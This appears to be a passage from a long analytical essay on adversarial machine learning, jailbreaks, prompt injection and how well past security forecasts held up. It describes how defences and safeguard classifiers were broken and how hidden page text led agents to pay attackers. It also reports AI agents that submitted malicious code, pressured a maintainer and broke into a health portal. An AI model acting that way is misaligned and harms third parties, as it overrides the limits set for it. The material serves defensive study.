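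Most of these defences were originally reported to keep attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign, one of the trained models, let through 2% of the attacks in a standard test of agents, but 96% of those that a search program found specifically for it. When the trusted parts of a prompt were marked, the old attacks succeeded about 1% of the time and the attacks found by search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Nasr and colleagues also compared the search program with people on a selection of scenarios. The program succeeded in 69% of them, and the human participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

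The last row of the table also shows the effect of keeping a defence's design secret. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with an instruction to summarise what the agent's tools returned. If the agent gives the same command in both runs, the command probably came from the tool output rather than the user. The search beat MELON 76% of the time without using any information about this design and 95% of the time with it, so secrecy lowered the success rate by only 19 percentage points.

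Nasr and colleagues obtained these results under conditions that favoured the attacker. They allowed large amounts of computing and did not try to measure how little would have been enough. The search program also received the detectors' confidence scores when attacking them, which a company would normally hide. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers. Their study shows that the original tests were unreliable, but not how much each defence would hinder an ordinary criminal.

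### Problems that are harder to state and to check

In the same talk, Carlini said it took him about two days to find out whether a defence for an image classifier worked, and doubted that anyone could do the same for a language model. In 2025, Rando and colleagues, including Carlini, argued more generally that the field now studies problems that are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate than the ones it had failed to solve.

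Their case rests partly on how hard it is to define a harmful answer and to search for the worst prompt. They add that defences against small changes to images could sometimes carry a mathematical guarantee, because the size of the change was explicitly limited. No current defence for language models offers anything comparable. Scoring can also be circular. If a defence blocks whatever a judge model calls harmful, and researchers use the same judge to count harmful answers, the defence gets a perfect score however many harmful answers the judge misses. A model that refuses every request would also look perfectly safe, so a fair test has to measure how useful the model remains.

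Rando and colleagues consider several replies, including that jailbreaks ought to be easier to prevent than adversarial images, since a model should never explain how to build a bomb, while an image classifier must still label a picture of guacamole as "guacamole". They answer that a user can split a dangerous question into harmless parts, which makes it hard to define what a model should never explain. Another reply is that newer models are plainly harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be generally true, but see hardly any improvement in the worst case.

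By 2026, Rando and colleagues had become more pessimistic. They titled their version for that year's International Conference on Machine Learning *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. In the earlier version, they had warned that another decade of work "may fail" to produce meaningful progress, and in the new one they say it "may be failing". Carlini and Florian Tramèr co-wrote both Rando and colleagues' paper and the study of 12 defences, so the two works are not independent judgements.

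### Jailbreaks that take longer to find

Some evidence favours the defences, and most of it measures how much effort it takes to break them. The AI Security Institute has its experts look for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work on a range of forbidden requests. It tested two leading systems, released six months apart, on questions about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the older system, using a method that was already public, and more than 7 hours to jailbreak the newer one, which required a new method.

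The institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so even the better system failed the test that Nasr and colleagues would apply. The roughly fortyfold increase compares only two systems, in the field that companies defend most heavily. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, describes another comparison, in which a jailbreak took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models remain easy to attack because their users can remove the refusals or switch off any added classifier. The institute attributes the gains mainly to companies' work on safeguards, since more capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak.

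Anthropic's constitutional classifiers monitor conversations with its model. To train them, Anthropic writes a list of rules, called the constitution, about what the model may and may not help with, and uses a language model to generate examples of both. The first version checked prompts and answers separately, and attackers could exploit this because neither classifier checked the whole exchange.

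Disguising a request in this way has a drawback for the attacker, as Dalvi and colleagues had assumed in 2004. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured it in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) by applying two such disguises to a difficult science test. Claude Opus 4 answered 74% of the questions correctly without a disguise, 32% with one and 49% with the other. The gap between the two disguises worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

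The new classifier reads each answer together with the prompt. People paid to attack it found two serious weaknesses in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old system. At the old rate, they would have found about four, so the difference could be chance. A later version needs less computation because a small classifier screens everything and passes only about a tenth of the traffic to a larger one. Attackers found five weaknesses in 569,000 queries, compared with about eleven expected at the old rate. This is better evidence of an improvement, although the questions and rewards had changed in the meantime.

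The final system also checks the model's internal activity, which adds little computation because the model produces that activity anyway. It flags 0.05% of ordinary traffic, while the first generation refused 0.38%. In 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. Experts outside the paid programme had found universal jailbreaks for the preceding version, though only with considerable effort and automated tools.

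A month later, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) described an automated attack that gets past the strongest safeguards in commercial use. It works without seeing a classifier's scores or gradients and needs no human-written attack to start from. Classifiers of this type had survived thousands of hours of human attempts to break them. But the attack is flagged many times while it searches, and the paper concludes that companies need to look for patterns across many conversations as well as judging each one. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues had proposed much the same defence against probing.

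### How much cost is enough

Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that defenders should aim to make attacks too resource-intensive for realistic attackers, rather than impossible. This reasoning is common in conventional security, where the effort needed to break a system is called its work factor. Nasr and colleagues agree that an attack is no threat if it requires enough resources, but their threshold is much higher. They don't think a defence provides the kind of security that cryptography does if a cluster of processors can break it in a day.

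The cost of breaking a leading model's defences now differs widely between companies. The research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models on requests for help with chemical, biological and computer attacks, and found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated cost of $14,000 (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Its technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, for which it found 63 and 18 universal jailbreaks. The leaderboard uses a sample of attacks, and a new attack designed for a particular model might do better. Even so, two companies had left their models open to methods that others could already stop, and an attacker who needs only one capable model will choose the cheapest to break.

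Other people can keep using a jailbreak until the company notices and fixes the weakness, and the cost of finding the jailbreak doesn't measure how long that takes either.

The AI Security Institute makes the modest claim that safeguards on the most capable models can delay when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available, giving governments and companies time to prepare. By this argument, a defence can be useful even if it doesn't last.

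Spam filtering offers some evidence that a defence can work in practice without being provably secure. Users of large mail services now see relatively little spam, although spammers still send it and nobody has proved that a filter can resist them. Mail companies retrain their filters, check where messages come from and block bulk senders, which makes spam less profitable. Lowd and Meek found in 2005 that frequent retraining was the only effective remedy for good word attacks. AI companies can retrain a screening classifier much faster than a large model.

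The comparison with spam is less reassuring when it comes to damage. A spammer usually has to deliver many messages to make a sale, but a single jailbreak that produces working instructions for a weapon may be enough to cause harm.

### Limiting what an agent can do

Another approach is to accept that the model will sometimes be fooled and limit the consequences. This applies the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions it needs for its task. The principle is much older than adversarial machine learning and was not among the defences proposed in 2006. None of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke works this way.

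In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed a design of this kind for agents. One language model receives only the user's request and turns it into a fixed plan. A second model reads the emails or web pages and extracts whatever the plan needs, such as a date or an address, but has no tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan, tracks which information came from outsiders, and blocks any step that breaks a rule, such as a rule against sending a confidential file to an address that appeared in an outsider's email.

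When the office worker asks her assistant to summarise her new mail, the plan is to fetch the messages, summarise them and show her the result. It has no step for sending anything, so no wording in the caterer's email can make the assistant forward her files. But the second model may still follow the instruction in the email's last line and praise the tomato soup.

The design is harder to apply when she asks the assistant to do whatever her manager's email requires. The assistant can't make a complete plan before it reads the email, and if the email can change the plan, so can a forged or altered one. The software could ask her to approve each new step, but she would then have to notice a step her manager wouldn't want, perhaps after approving twenty harmless ones.

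## Who attacks, which systems and how often

How good a defence has to be depends on how many people attack and what they stand to gain. The early papers on adversarial machine learning contain little about either. The two most definite forecasts of the period came from outside the field, one from a software executive and one from a programmer, and both were about spam.

### Two forecasts about spam

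In January 2004 Bill Gates, then chairman of Microsoft, told an audience at the World Economic Forum that "two years from now, spam will be solved". Under the remedies described in CBS News' *Gates*, senders would have to prove who they were. They might also have to solve a puzzle that only a person can solve, or have their computer do a calculation that is easy for a few messages but impractical for millions. People could also charge strangers for reading their mail and waive the fee for a long-lost relative. Gates expected payment to win in the long run. According to the Irish Examiner's *Gates vows to have spam swallowed in two years*, he did not consider filters the "magic solution" because spammers were already using random words.

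Ten months later Gates gave himself another two years, as Virus Bulletin noted in *Most-spammed sees end in sight* (2004). When the original deadline passed, CRN's *Bill Gates' Spam Prediction Misses Target* reported that neither Microsoft's system for checking senders nor Yahoo's had broad support, and that payment was no closer to adoption than it had been in 2004. The security firm MX Logic put spam at 77% of all email in 2004 and 68% in 2005. A blogger wrote in *What happened to the promised spam solution* (2006) that spam had become much worse, partly because spammers now sent it through botnets (networks of hijacked computers).

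Botnets also explain why requiring a computational puzzle for each email would have done little to stop spam. If each message takes ten seconds of computing, a mailing to 250 million addresses takes one computer about 29,000 days, which no honest business would pay for. A spammer who controls 29,000 hijacked computers finishes in a day, and the computers' owners pay for the electricity. Charging for email had a similar flaw. In *Bill Gates' Spam Solution Prediction Rings Hollow* (Prince, 2009), the analyst Chenxi Wang says it doesn't work when nobody can track the spammers down.

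Gates was arguably half right. A Microsoft spokesman gave Datamation a softer version of the forecast, saying spam would fall to a manageable level and become "almost an afterthought". By 2006 one analyst, Maurene Caplan Grey, thought filtering had already achieved that. A Gmail user reported in *Bill Gates was right about spam* (2008) that the service had caught 19,326 spam messages in 30 days without missing one or blocking any legitimate mail. EmailCloud's *2004*, a recent look back at the forecast, says spam makes up roughly 45–50% of email sent, but recipients see almost none of it.

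Inboxes became usable, but later than Gates predicted and mainly because of the filters he had played down. Sender authentication eventually spread, and large mail services now require it of bulk senders, but puzzles and payment never caught on. Gates also didn't define "solved", so someone counting messages sent and someone looking at an inbox could disagree about whether he was right.

Gates mostly wanted to make spam dearer to send. The programmer Paul Graham wanted to make it earn less. Leaving aside fixed costs, a mailing pays if

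r × v > c

where r is the share of recipients who respond, v is what the spammer earns from each response and c is the cost of sending one message. In Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, the essay that made learned filters popular, the argument is that good enough filters would push r so low that spammers would stop. Graham (2002), in *Will Filters Kill Spam?*, put numbers on this. One spammer charged $22,000 to mail 250 million addresses, and response rates could be as low as 15 per million. At that rate the customer gets 3,750 responses for about $6 each. If filters stop 99% of the messages, each response costs nearly $590.

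Response rates did collapse. Prince cites a study of a botnet in which 350 million advertisements for a pharmacy led to only 28 visits to its purchase page. At that rate, Graham's $22,000 mailing would bring 20 visits. Graham's inequality was right, but he treated the cost of sending, c, as fixed. It had fallen too, because the botnet's computers belonged to other people, so spam stayed profitable.

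Graham's guesses about tactics were mixed. He expected filters to squeeze spam into a short, bland note with a link, which fairly describes much phishing today, and he expected filters to rely more and more on headers and addresses. He did not think spammers could get past filters by padding messages with neutral words. His own filter used only the fifteen most telling words in a message, so neutral words could not outweigh an incriminating one, and the words that would help differed from person to person. Within two years Wittel and Wu had got a padded advertisement past SpamBayes, and Lowd and Meek then found good words that worked on filters trained on the mail of many Hotmail users. Graham had urged the big providers to ship filters trained on everybody's mail, because careless users would never train their own. The advice was sensible, but it gave spammers a single target. He also thought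 image spam would be easy to catch, but it flooded inboxes about three years later.

In 2003 Graham proposed filters that would automatically visit every link in suspected spam, so that a large mailing would overwhelm the spammer's own website. Willison (2003), in *Fighting Filters and DDoS*, objected that a malicious sender could aim all those filters at any site by putting its address in a message. Nineteen years later Willison named prompt injection, which exploits much the same weakness. In both cases, a stranger's email can direct software that has some power to act.

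### Attacks that do not pay

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), considered sophisticated evasion of learned intrusion detectors a small risk in many settings. Evading a particular detector takes time and expertise, they argued, while most attackers weren't after a particular victim and broke into whatever was easiest. They also asked why network operators hardly used the learned detectors that academics kept publishing. They mainly blamed false alarms, the variety of normal traffic and the difficulty of explaining to an operator what an alarm meant, and they advised researchers to deal with those problems first.

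Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research set out the economic side of this in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). Most internet users come through each year unharmed, even though most have some weak link and security experts often say that a system is only as strong as its weakest link. Florêncio and Herley's explanation is that a criminal who attacks millions of people has to make a profit on average, not just in the cases that work. They give the example of a bank account that opens to anyone who knows the name of the owner's dog. Suppose finding out a dog's name costs $1 and one account in 10,000 yields $1,000. Attacking a million people then costs $1 million and brings in $100,000, so the attacker loses $900,000 even though each of the hundred victims was an easy target.

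This reasoning implies that many attacks that work in a laboratory will hardly ever happen in practice, which fits the record of gradient attacks on classifiers quite well. It predicts jailbreaks poorly, because a user who wants a chatbot to say something forbidden is attacking only one system, spends almost nothing per attempt and may be doing it for fun. An attack that is unprofitable when a person has to research each victim may also become profitable when a language model can do the research cheaply.

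### What companies reported

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed staff at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), one of two surveys of people in industry. Most of the organisations were in fields such as security, finance and health care. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 did nothing to secure their machine learning systems. When asked which attack would hurt them most, ten organisations chose poisoning, six chose model stealing and two chose adversarial examples, although researchers had by then written thousands of papers on adversarial examples. Kumar and colleagues thought the fame of Microsoft's chatbot Tay might explain the worry about poisoning. One security analyst, who dealt daily with malware and targeted phishing, said that adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic".

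Those answers measure how much respondents fear attacks. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever actually circumvented their AI systems, and 24 said yes. Of the 24 descriptions they gave, nine were blank or too vague to classify, six were data breaches, and four were ordinary security problems such as criminals using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The other five were attacks on machine learning, three of them evasion and two poisoning. Two of the evasion cases were image-recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, and the people who reported them doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose.

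In the best-described case, a partner company's employees, hired to label training data, felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. The early papers had set such cases aside, and Huang and colleagues had assumed that people who label data inside an organisation want the model to succeed.

The five cases that Grosse and colleagues found among 139 people suggest that in 2022 few practitioners had knowingly met such an attack. The survey can't establish an attack rate, because the researchers recruited volunteers through their own contacts and online groups, the respondents worked on anything from podcasts to clinical data, and a company can't report an attack it never noticed. The survey also predates the release of ChatGPT.

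### Instructions found on live websites

There is now something closer to a full count of attacks on language models. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of a monthly copy of the public web from October 2025 for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection. They then removed tutorials and news stories from the matches through a mix of grouping and reading. Out of 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts, 9,676 pages on 285 hosts contained a genuine injection, which is about eight pages per million and one host in 87,000.

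Site operators themselves placed about 81% of the instances, while visitors leaving comments placed under 2%. Khodayari and colleagues also searched two indexes of internet-connected machines, which brought the total to 15,387 instances. They sorted these by apparent aim, and an instance could have more than one.

| Apparent aim | Instances | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the software reading the page, mostly by making it write nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
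| Protect personal information or copyrighted text from reuse | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the model's task, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, a source or a person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Much of this activity comes from people defending their websites against crawlers. A site owner who hides a line asking AI systems to return random numbers is using an attacker's technique, but does so because they object to a company taking their text without permission.

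The search can miss the most important attacks, because an instruction that a thief words in a new way matches none of the 4,000 phrases. It also doesn't cover email, where an attacker can choose the victim. It counts attempts, and nobody looked for actual victims. To estimate the effect of these attempts, Khodayari and colleagues gave pages with injections to 13 models in 5,200 trials. Smaller models that received the page as plain text complied most often, in up to 8% of cases. When the page kept its structure, models complied in about 1% of cases or fewer.

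Google ran a similar search in 2026, on monthly copies of two to three billion pages, and found a similar mix of pranks, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI agents away. It also found a few attempts at data theft, which looked like experiments, and some instructions to delete the files on a user's machine. The more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025 did not appear in significant numbers. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no totals, so the rise could have been from 50 cases to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. The company expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication, because attackers who mislead agents can now get them to do more.

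By July there were campaigns with a plainly criminal purpose. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two that the security company Zscaler found. One used a fake documentation page for a programming library, pushed up the search results. Hidden text on the page said that a coding agent had to buy a $3 licence key by sending money to a cryptocurrency wallet. The other presented a copy of a cryptocurrency service as the real one. In a test, Zscaler sent its own agent to the payment page using 26 different models, and the agent made the payment when running on four of them. Mascellino names no victim of either campaign.

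Such a scheme might stay rare because it earns little. If a thousand agents visited the page and paid as often as Zscaler's models did, the operator would collect about $460. But the page can stay online for years at almost no cost, and the scheme would be far more attractive if agents were allowed to spend more than $3.

Criminals also advertise prompt injection tools on closed forums, with subscriptions from about $150 a month, according to the security firm Proofpoint (Tarre, 2026, *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*). The advertisements are better evidence that sellers hope for customers than that the tools work. Proofpoint, like Zscaler, also sells protection against the attacks it reports.

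### The targets named at Dagstuhl

The counts from live websites also help to check the one list of future targets that the early researchers left. In 2012 the Dagstuhl workshop named six applications outside computer security where similar problems might arise: social media spam, plagiarism detection, authorship identification, copyright enforcement, computer vision (especially biometrics) and sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is favourable or hostile). The list has no dates or order of importance, so it predicts where attackers would go but not how often they would attack.

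The workshop's prediction about computer vision clearly came true. Fraudsters in China attacked exactly the kind of biometric check it had in mind, feeding moving images of strangers' faces to a recognition system for money. The prediction about social media spam also came true, though it was a safe one to make in 2012. One of Grosse and colleagues' respondents had watched users try different comments to learn what triggered the abuse and spam filters, then share the results.

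The prediction that people would attack sentiment analysis came true in an altered form. Few people now attack programs that only label reviews as good or bad, but Khodayari and colleagues found 502 hidden instructions, on 85 hosts, for a model to review something favourably. Another 48 were meant to make hiring software favour a job candidate.

The workshop expected people to disguise copied material so that copyright enforcement software would miss it. On the web in 2025, 2,051 injections asserted copyright or forbade reuse. In these cases the roles are reversed, because the rights holder plants the hostile input and the owner of the learning system is accused of copying.

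Problems did arise in the two fields that the workshop's participants chose, but they didn't foresee what kind. Language models have made the questions about plagiarism and authorship outdated. Software that compares an essay with published texts can't find a match for one that a model has just written, so teachers now want to know whether a person wrote it. The website operators who plant tests for AI visitors also want to know whether a person is filling in their forms.

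Every system on the list judges something. The list doesn't include an assistant that can both read and send mail, or an agent that can spend money.

### Crimes and demonstrations

The largest thefts in this record were committed using language models, which is different from attacking one. Constantin (2026), in *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan*, reports findings by the security company Gambit about an operation that used Claude, DeepSeek and GLM models to break into organisations, at a cost of about $25 for each scan of a target. According to Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records*, a single operator made more than 100 attacks and compromised 27 organisations. This case therefore has counts of both attacks and victims, but it fits the early threat models only to the extent that the operator had to defeat a model's safeguards to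 use it.

In another case the offender did use a jailbroken model. Faisal (2026), in *A Low-Skilled Hacker Let a Jailbroken AI Agent Rob European Banks*, recounts the security firm SOCRadar's reconstruction of the attacks. Over nine days a man with little technical skill typed 1,801 instructions in misspelled French, and an agent turned them into attacks on more than 50 European banks, insurers and town halls. SOCRadar found 10 gigabytes of stolen data on a server he had left open. The jailbreak was an attack on the model in the sense used in early adversarial machine learning, but it harmed people who had never used the model. Reports disagree on how common this is. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers' use of generative models as reaching industrial scale, while Sophos' *AI in the underground* found that only a limited number of offenders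 had built such models into their tools for deceiving people.

Lists of incidents are hard to use because they mix events of different kinds. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) has an appendix that includes researchers' experiments, a leak of Bing Chat's instructions, and the case of Sewell Setzer III, a teenager who died after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. It also includes a flaw that let a hidden instruction make GitLab's coding assistant send out private source code, and a flaw in a Microsoft product that scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity. That score rates what an attacker could do, and Microsoft reported no exploitation by criminals. Research teams published four flaws in agents in July 2026, also based on demonstrations.

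Published warnings about software flaws have the same limit. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined 295 of them for software connected with language models and found no type of weakness specific to these models. The most common weakness was code injection, an old and familiar mistake. That supports Sommer and Paxson's view that an attacker will often find an easier way into a system than through its learned part. But a database organised around conventional flaws may have no good category for a model that follows instructions from the wrong person.

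*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) drew on a collection of 932 papers about attacking language models or making them safer, published between 2023 and mid-2026. Khodayari and colleagues found 13 attempts to steal data in their whole search. The two numbers count different things, but someone who judged the danger only by the literature would expect far more theft than anyone has documented.

Of the attacks that the early papers described, jailbreaking has known offenders and victims, and the distillation campaigns are the largest by volume. Prompt injection has real offenders, but none of these counts identifies a person who lost money or data to it. Some victims may not know, because a successful injection can make an assistant hide what it did. Losses would show in records of what people's agents did after reading a page, but none of the searches had access to those records.

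### Attacks without an attacker

Kumar and colleagues limited their survey to failures caused by a malicious attacker, as nearly everyone in the field had done since 2004. That limit excludes some of the most serious incidents of 2026. In July the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and its cybersecurity safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on the person who maintained it. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario, the model attacked just as often after being told that its target was a real, unrelated person, although when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour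 by its own agents, according to *Fortune*. In one, in June, an agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and *Information Age* reports that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable. None of these cases required an outsider to tamper with anything, and the people at risk were third parties, who are not part of the game that Huang and colleagues described.

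## What the record implies for forecasts of AI security

Companies and governments have to decide now how far to trust AI systems that they will use for years. The early papers are one of the few sets of expectations about AI security old enough to compare with what followed. But we can't judge the early researchers' calibration from them, because that means comparing the probabilities forecasters state with how often the events happen, and these researchers stated no probabilities. *Adversarial Machine Learning Challenges* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019), the closing chapter of a book on their work, sums up five contributions and lists open problems. Listing a problem as open doesn't predict whether anyone will solve it, so neither outcome would show that the researchers were wrong.

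### What makes a forecast scorable

Forecasters usually score a yes-or-no prediction with the Brier score:

score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Forecasting 90% instead of 50% therefore improves the score by 0.24 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.56 if it doesn't.

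One score reveals almost nothing about calibration, which needs many forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to each of a long series of events, and 60% of them happen. With q for the true frequency, the average score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)² = 0.24 + 0.01 = 0.25

The 0.01 is the penalty for poor calibration. With a hundred such events, chance alone typically moves the observed frequency by about five percentage points, so an error of ten points is barely detectable. The early papers contain perhaps a dozen statements that later events could contradict. Even if each had come with a probability, there would have been too few to measure calibration.

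Comparing scores from different sites also requires care, because sites may calculate them differently. Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster, reports in *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022* an average of 0.23 on Good Judgment Open, where the median was 0.301 and lower is better. The site adds the squared errors for both possible outcomes, so answering 50% every time would score 0.5. Where only one outcome is counted, the same answers would score 0.25, and a score of 0.23 would be barely better than guessing.

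To be scored, a forecast also needs a deadline and a rule for deciding what happened. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), an average of 38 days passed between a prediction and its outcome, while Barreno and colleagues published their taxonomy sixteen years before anyone publicly demonstrated prompt injection. Writing the rule is difficult even for well-prepared questions. According to Open Philanthropy, only 69 of 111 Metaculus questions on AI progress had resolved unambiguously by June 2023.

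### The forecasts that Steinhardt commissioned

One set of forecasts meets these conditions and includes a measure of security. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best results on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. Three of the benchmarks were MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams) and Something Something v2 (video classification). The fourth was robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Robust accuracy is the share of pictures a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter each one within a set limit.

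The forecasters gave probability distributions, so Steinhardt could check both how far each result was from their median and whether it fell inside their 90% interval.

| Benchmark | Median forecast for June 2022 | Result | Inside the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

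If the intervals had been accurate and the four results independent, two or more misses would have happened about 5% of the time. But MATH and MMLU both measured language models, so their two misses were closer to one independent miss than two. Hypermind's software also limited how wide some intervals could be. Robust accuracy was the only result that fell below its median forecast.

The Hypermind forecasters revised their numbers for 2023, and Steinhardt also made forecasts. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, written in July 2022, set out which models were eligible and where their results had to appear. Steinhardt's median forecasts were 73% for MATH, with an 80% interval from 55% to 90%, and 82% for MMLU. Hypermind's medians at the time were 64.1% for MATH and 72.5% for MMLU. The results were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that both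 results fell well within Steinhardt's own distributions, while the MMLU result was again far outside Hypermind's, so a year of feedback had helped Steinhardt more than the Hypermind forecasters.

The 2021 forecasts of mathematics performance did badly for the later years. The median forecasts for MATH were 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025, with an interval of roughly 40% to 60% for 2025. A separate Metaculus question, *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025* (Barnett, 2021), resolved at 94.8% in January 2025, six months before the deadline for the 2025 forecast.

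Steinhardt didn't score the robustness forecasts in the 2023 review, but results on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, allow a rough comparison. The best 2023 entry that *Auto-ART* (2026) lists reached 70.69%, so the field reached 70.4% about a year later than forecasters expected. The highest figure in Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026) is 75.28%, from a network that *MeanSparse* introduced in June 2024. None of the 98 models in that comparison dates from after 2024, so the record appears to have still been 75.28% in June 2025, when the last of Steinhardt's deadlines passed, and in July 2026. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead puts a model by Bartoldson and colleagues first, which has the same underlying design as the *MeanSparse* network.

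### A line that stopped rising

In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini plotted the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 over time. Progress was roughly linear up to 2020, which made Carlini fairly optimistic. At that rate, accuracy would have reached about 90% by the time of the talk. Instead, progress levelled off, although researchers had written about nine thousand papers on the problem.

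"Plateau" is a slightly strong word for the years just after 2020. The best entries rose from about 66% in 2021 to 75% in 2024, about three points a year. At that pace, they would take another five years to reach 90%. The absence of later records could mean that progress has become very difficult or that many researchers have moved to language models.

A perfect score may also be the wrong target. Scaling laws fitted in 2024 predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% however large the models became. Human accuracy on the altered pictures also levelled off near 90%, because some of the pictures no longer matched their original labels.

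Robustness also lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures, which the robust accuracy figure doesn't measure. The network with 75.28% robust accuracy classifies 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, while Bunzel gives 99.5% for the best ordinary model. A company that switched to the robust network would get about thirteen times as many errors on these pictures.

The record suggests that a forecast of capability is a poor substitute for a forecast of security. Between 2021 and 2025 the best MATH score rose by almost 90 percentage points, while robust accuracy on small pictures rose by about ten. The record doesn't establish that capabilities always arrive sooner than forecasters expect, or that security always arrives later. An earlier analysis of 64 Metaculus questions on AI, which Open Philanthropy cites, found weak signs that forecasters had expected too much progress, and the evidence on security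 comes from a single benchmark.

### The five-year horizon of 2018

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2018 report by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues, covered technologies that had at least been demonstrated in research or that the group considered plausible within five years. Most of the report is about people using AI to attack others, but it also predicted that adversarial examples and data poisoning would become practical threats to AI systems themselves. Its scenarios included backdoors in consumer models and the copying of a company's model by querying it.

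The report's forecast horizon ended in February 2023. Strictly, that horizon applied only to the technology, so using it to judge predictions about actual attacks is a demanding test, but no other date is available.

Evasion did happen in that period, as the Chinese face-recognition fraud and the altered phishing pages show. Neither used the computed adversarial examples that researchers were studying, so the forecast was right about the attackers' aim but mostly wrong about their method. The forecast deserves less credit for poisoning, because the best-documented campaign, against Gmail's spam filter, began in November 2017, before the report came out. A backdoor planted by an outsider in a consumer model would have strongly supported the forecast, but there is still no clear public case of one.

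The prediction that attackers would copy models by querying them came true late. Researchers had copied small commercial models this way in 2016, but the large campaigns against language models became public only in February 2026. The report did not predict prompt injection, which Riley Goodside demonstrated in September 2022, or the jailbreaks that users wrote for ChatGPT within days of its release that November, though both appeared within its five-year forecast period.

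On this evidence, the 2018 report was better at naming kinds of attack than at judging when they would matter. This pattern is common. The investors and researchers who produce the yearly State of AI Report have graded their own forecasts since 2018, and State of AI Report's *Predictions* attributes the misses to timing more than direction. It also says that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast." The Berkeley papers made no predictions that could be wrong on time, which is one reason they look so good in retrospect.

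### From past failures to the next one

People who doubt that language models will become secure often argue from the record: attackers have beaten every earlier kind of learned system, so they will beat the next. Laplace's rule of succession turns such a record into a rough probability. After n trials that all ended the same way, it gives the next one a chance of

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

of ending that way too. Naive Bayes filters, maximum entropy filters, support vector machines, neural networks for images and language models make five, which gives 6/7, or 86%. Counting the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke in 2025 gives 13/14, or 93%. The answer depends on what counts as a trial, and the rule assumes that each trial is independent and resembles the next. These weren't independent, since the same methods, and often the same people, broke many of the systems.

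The probability also depends on what "beaten" means. The record strongly supports the prediction that skilled attackers with enough attempts will get a new general-purpose model to misbehave at least once. It is much less useful for predicting how much effort they will need. The UK AI Security Institute jailbroke both of the systems it compared on biological misuse, but the newer one took hours instead of minutes. A prediction only that both would fail would have been correct, but it would have missed the increase in time, which is the change that matters to a defender.

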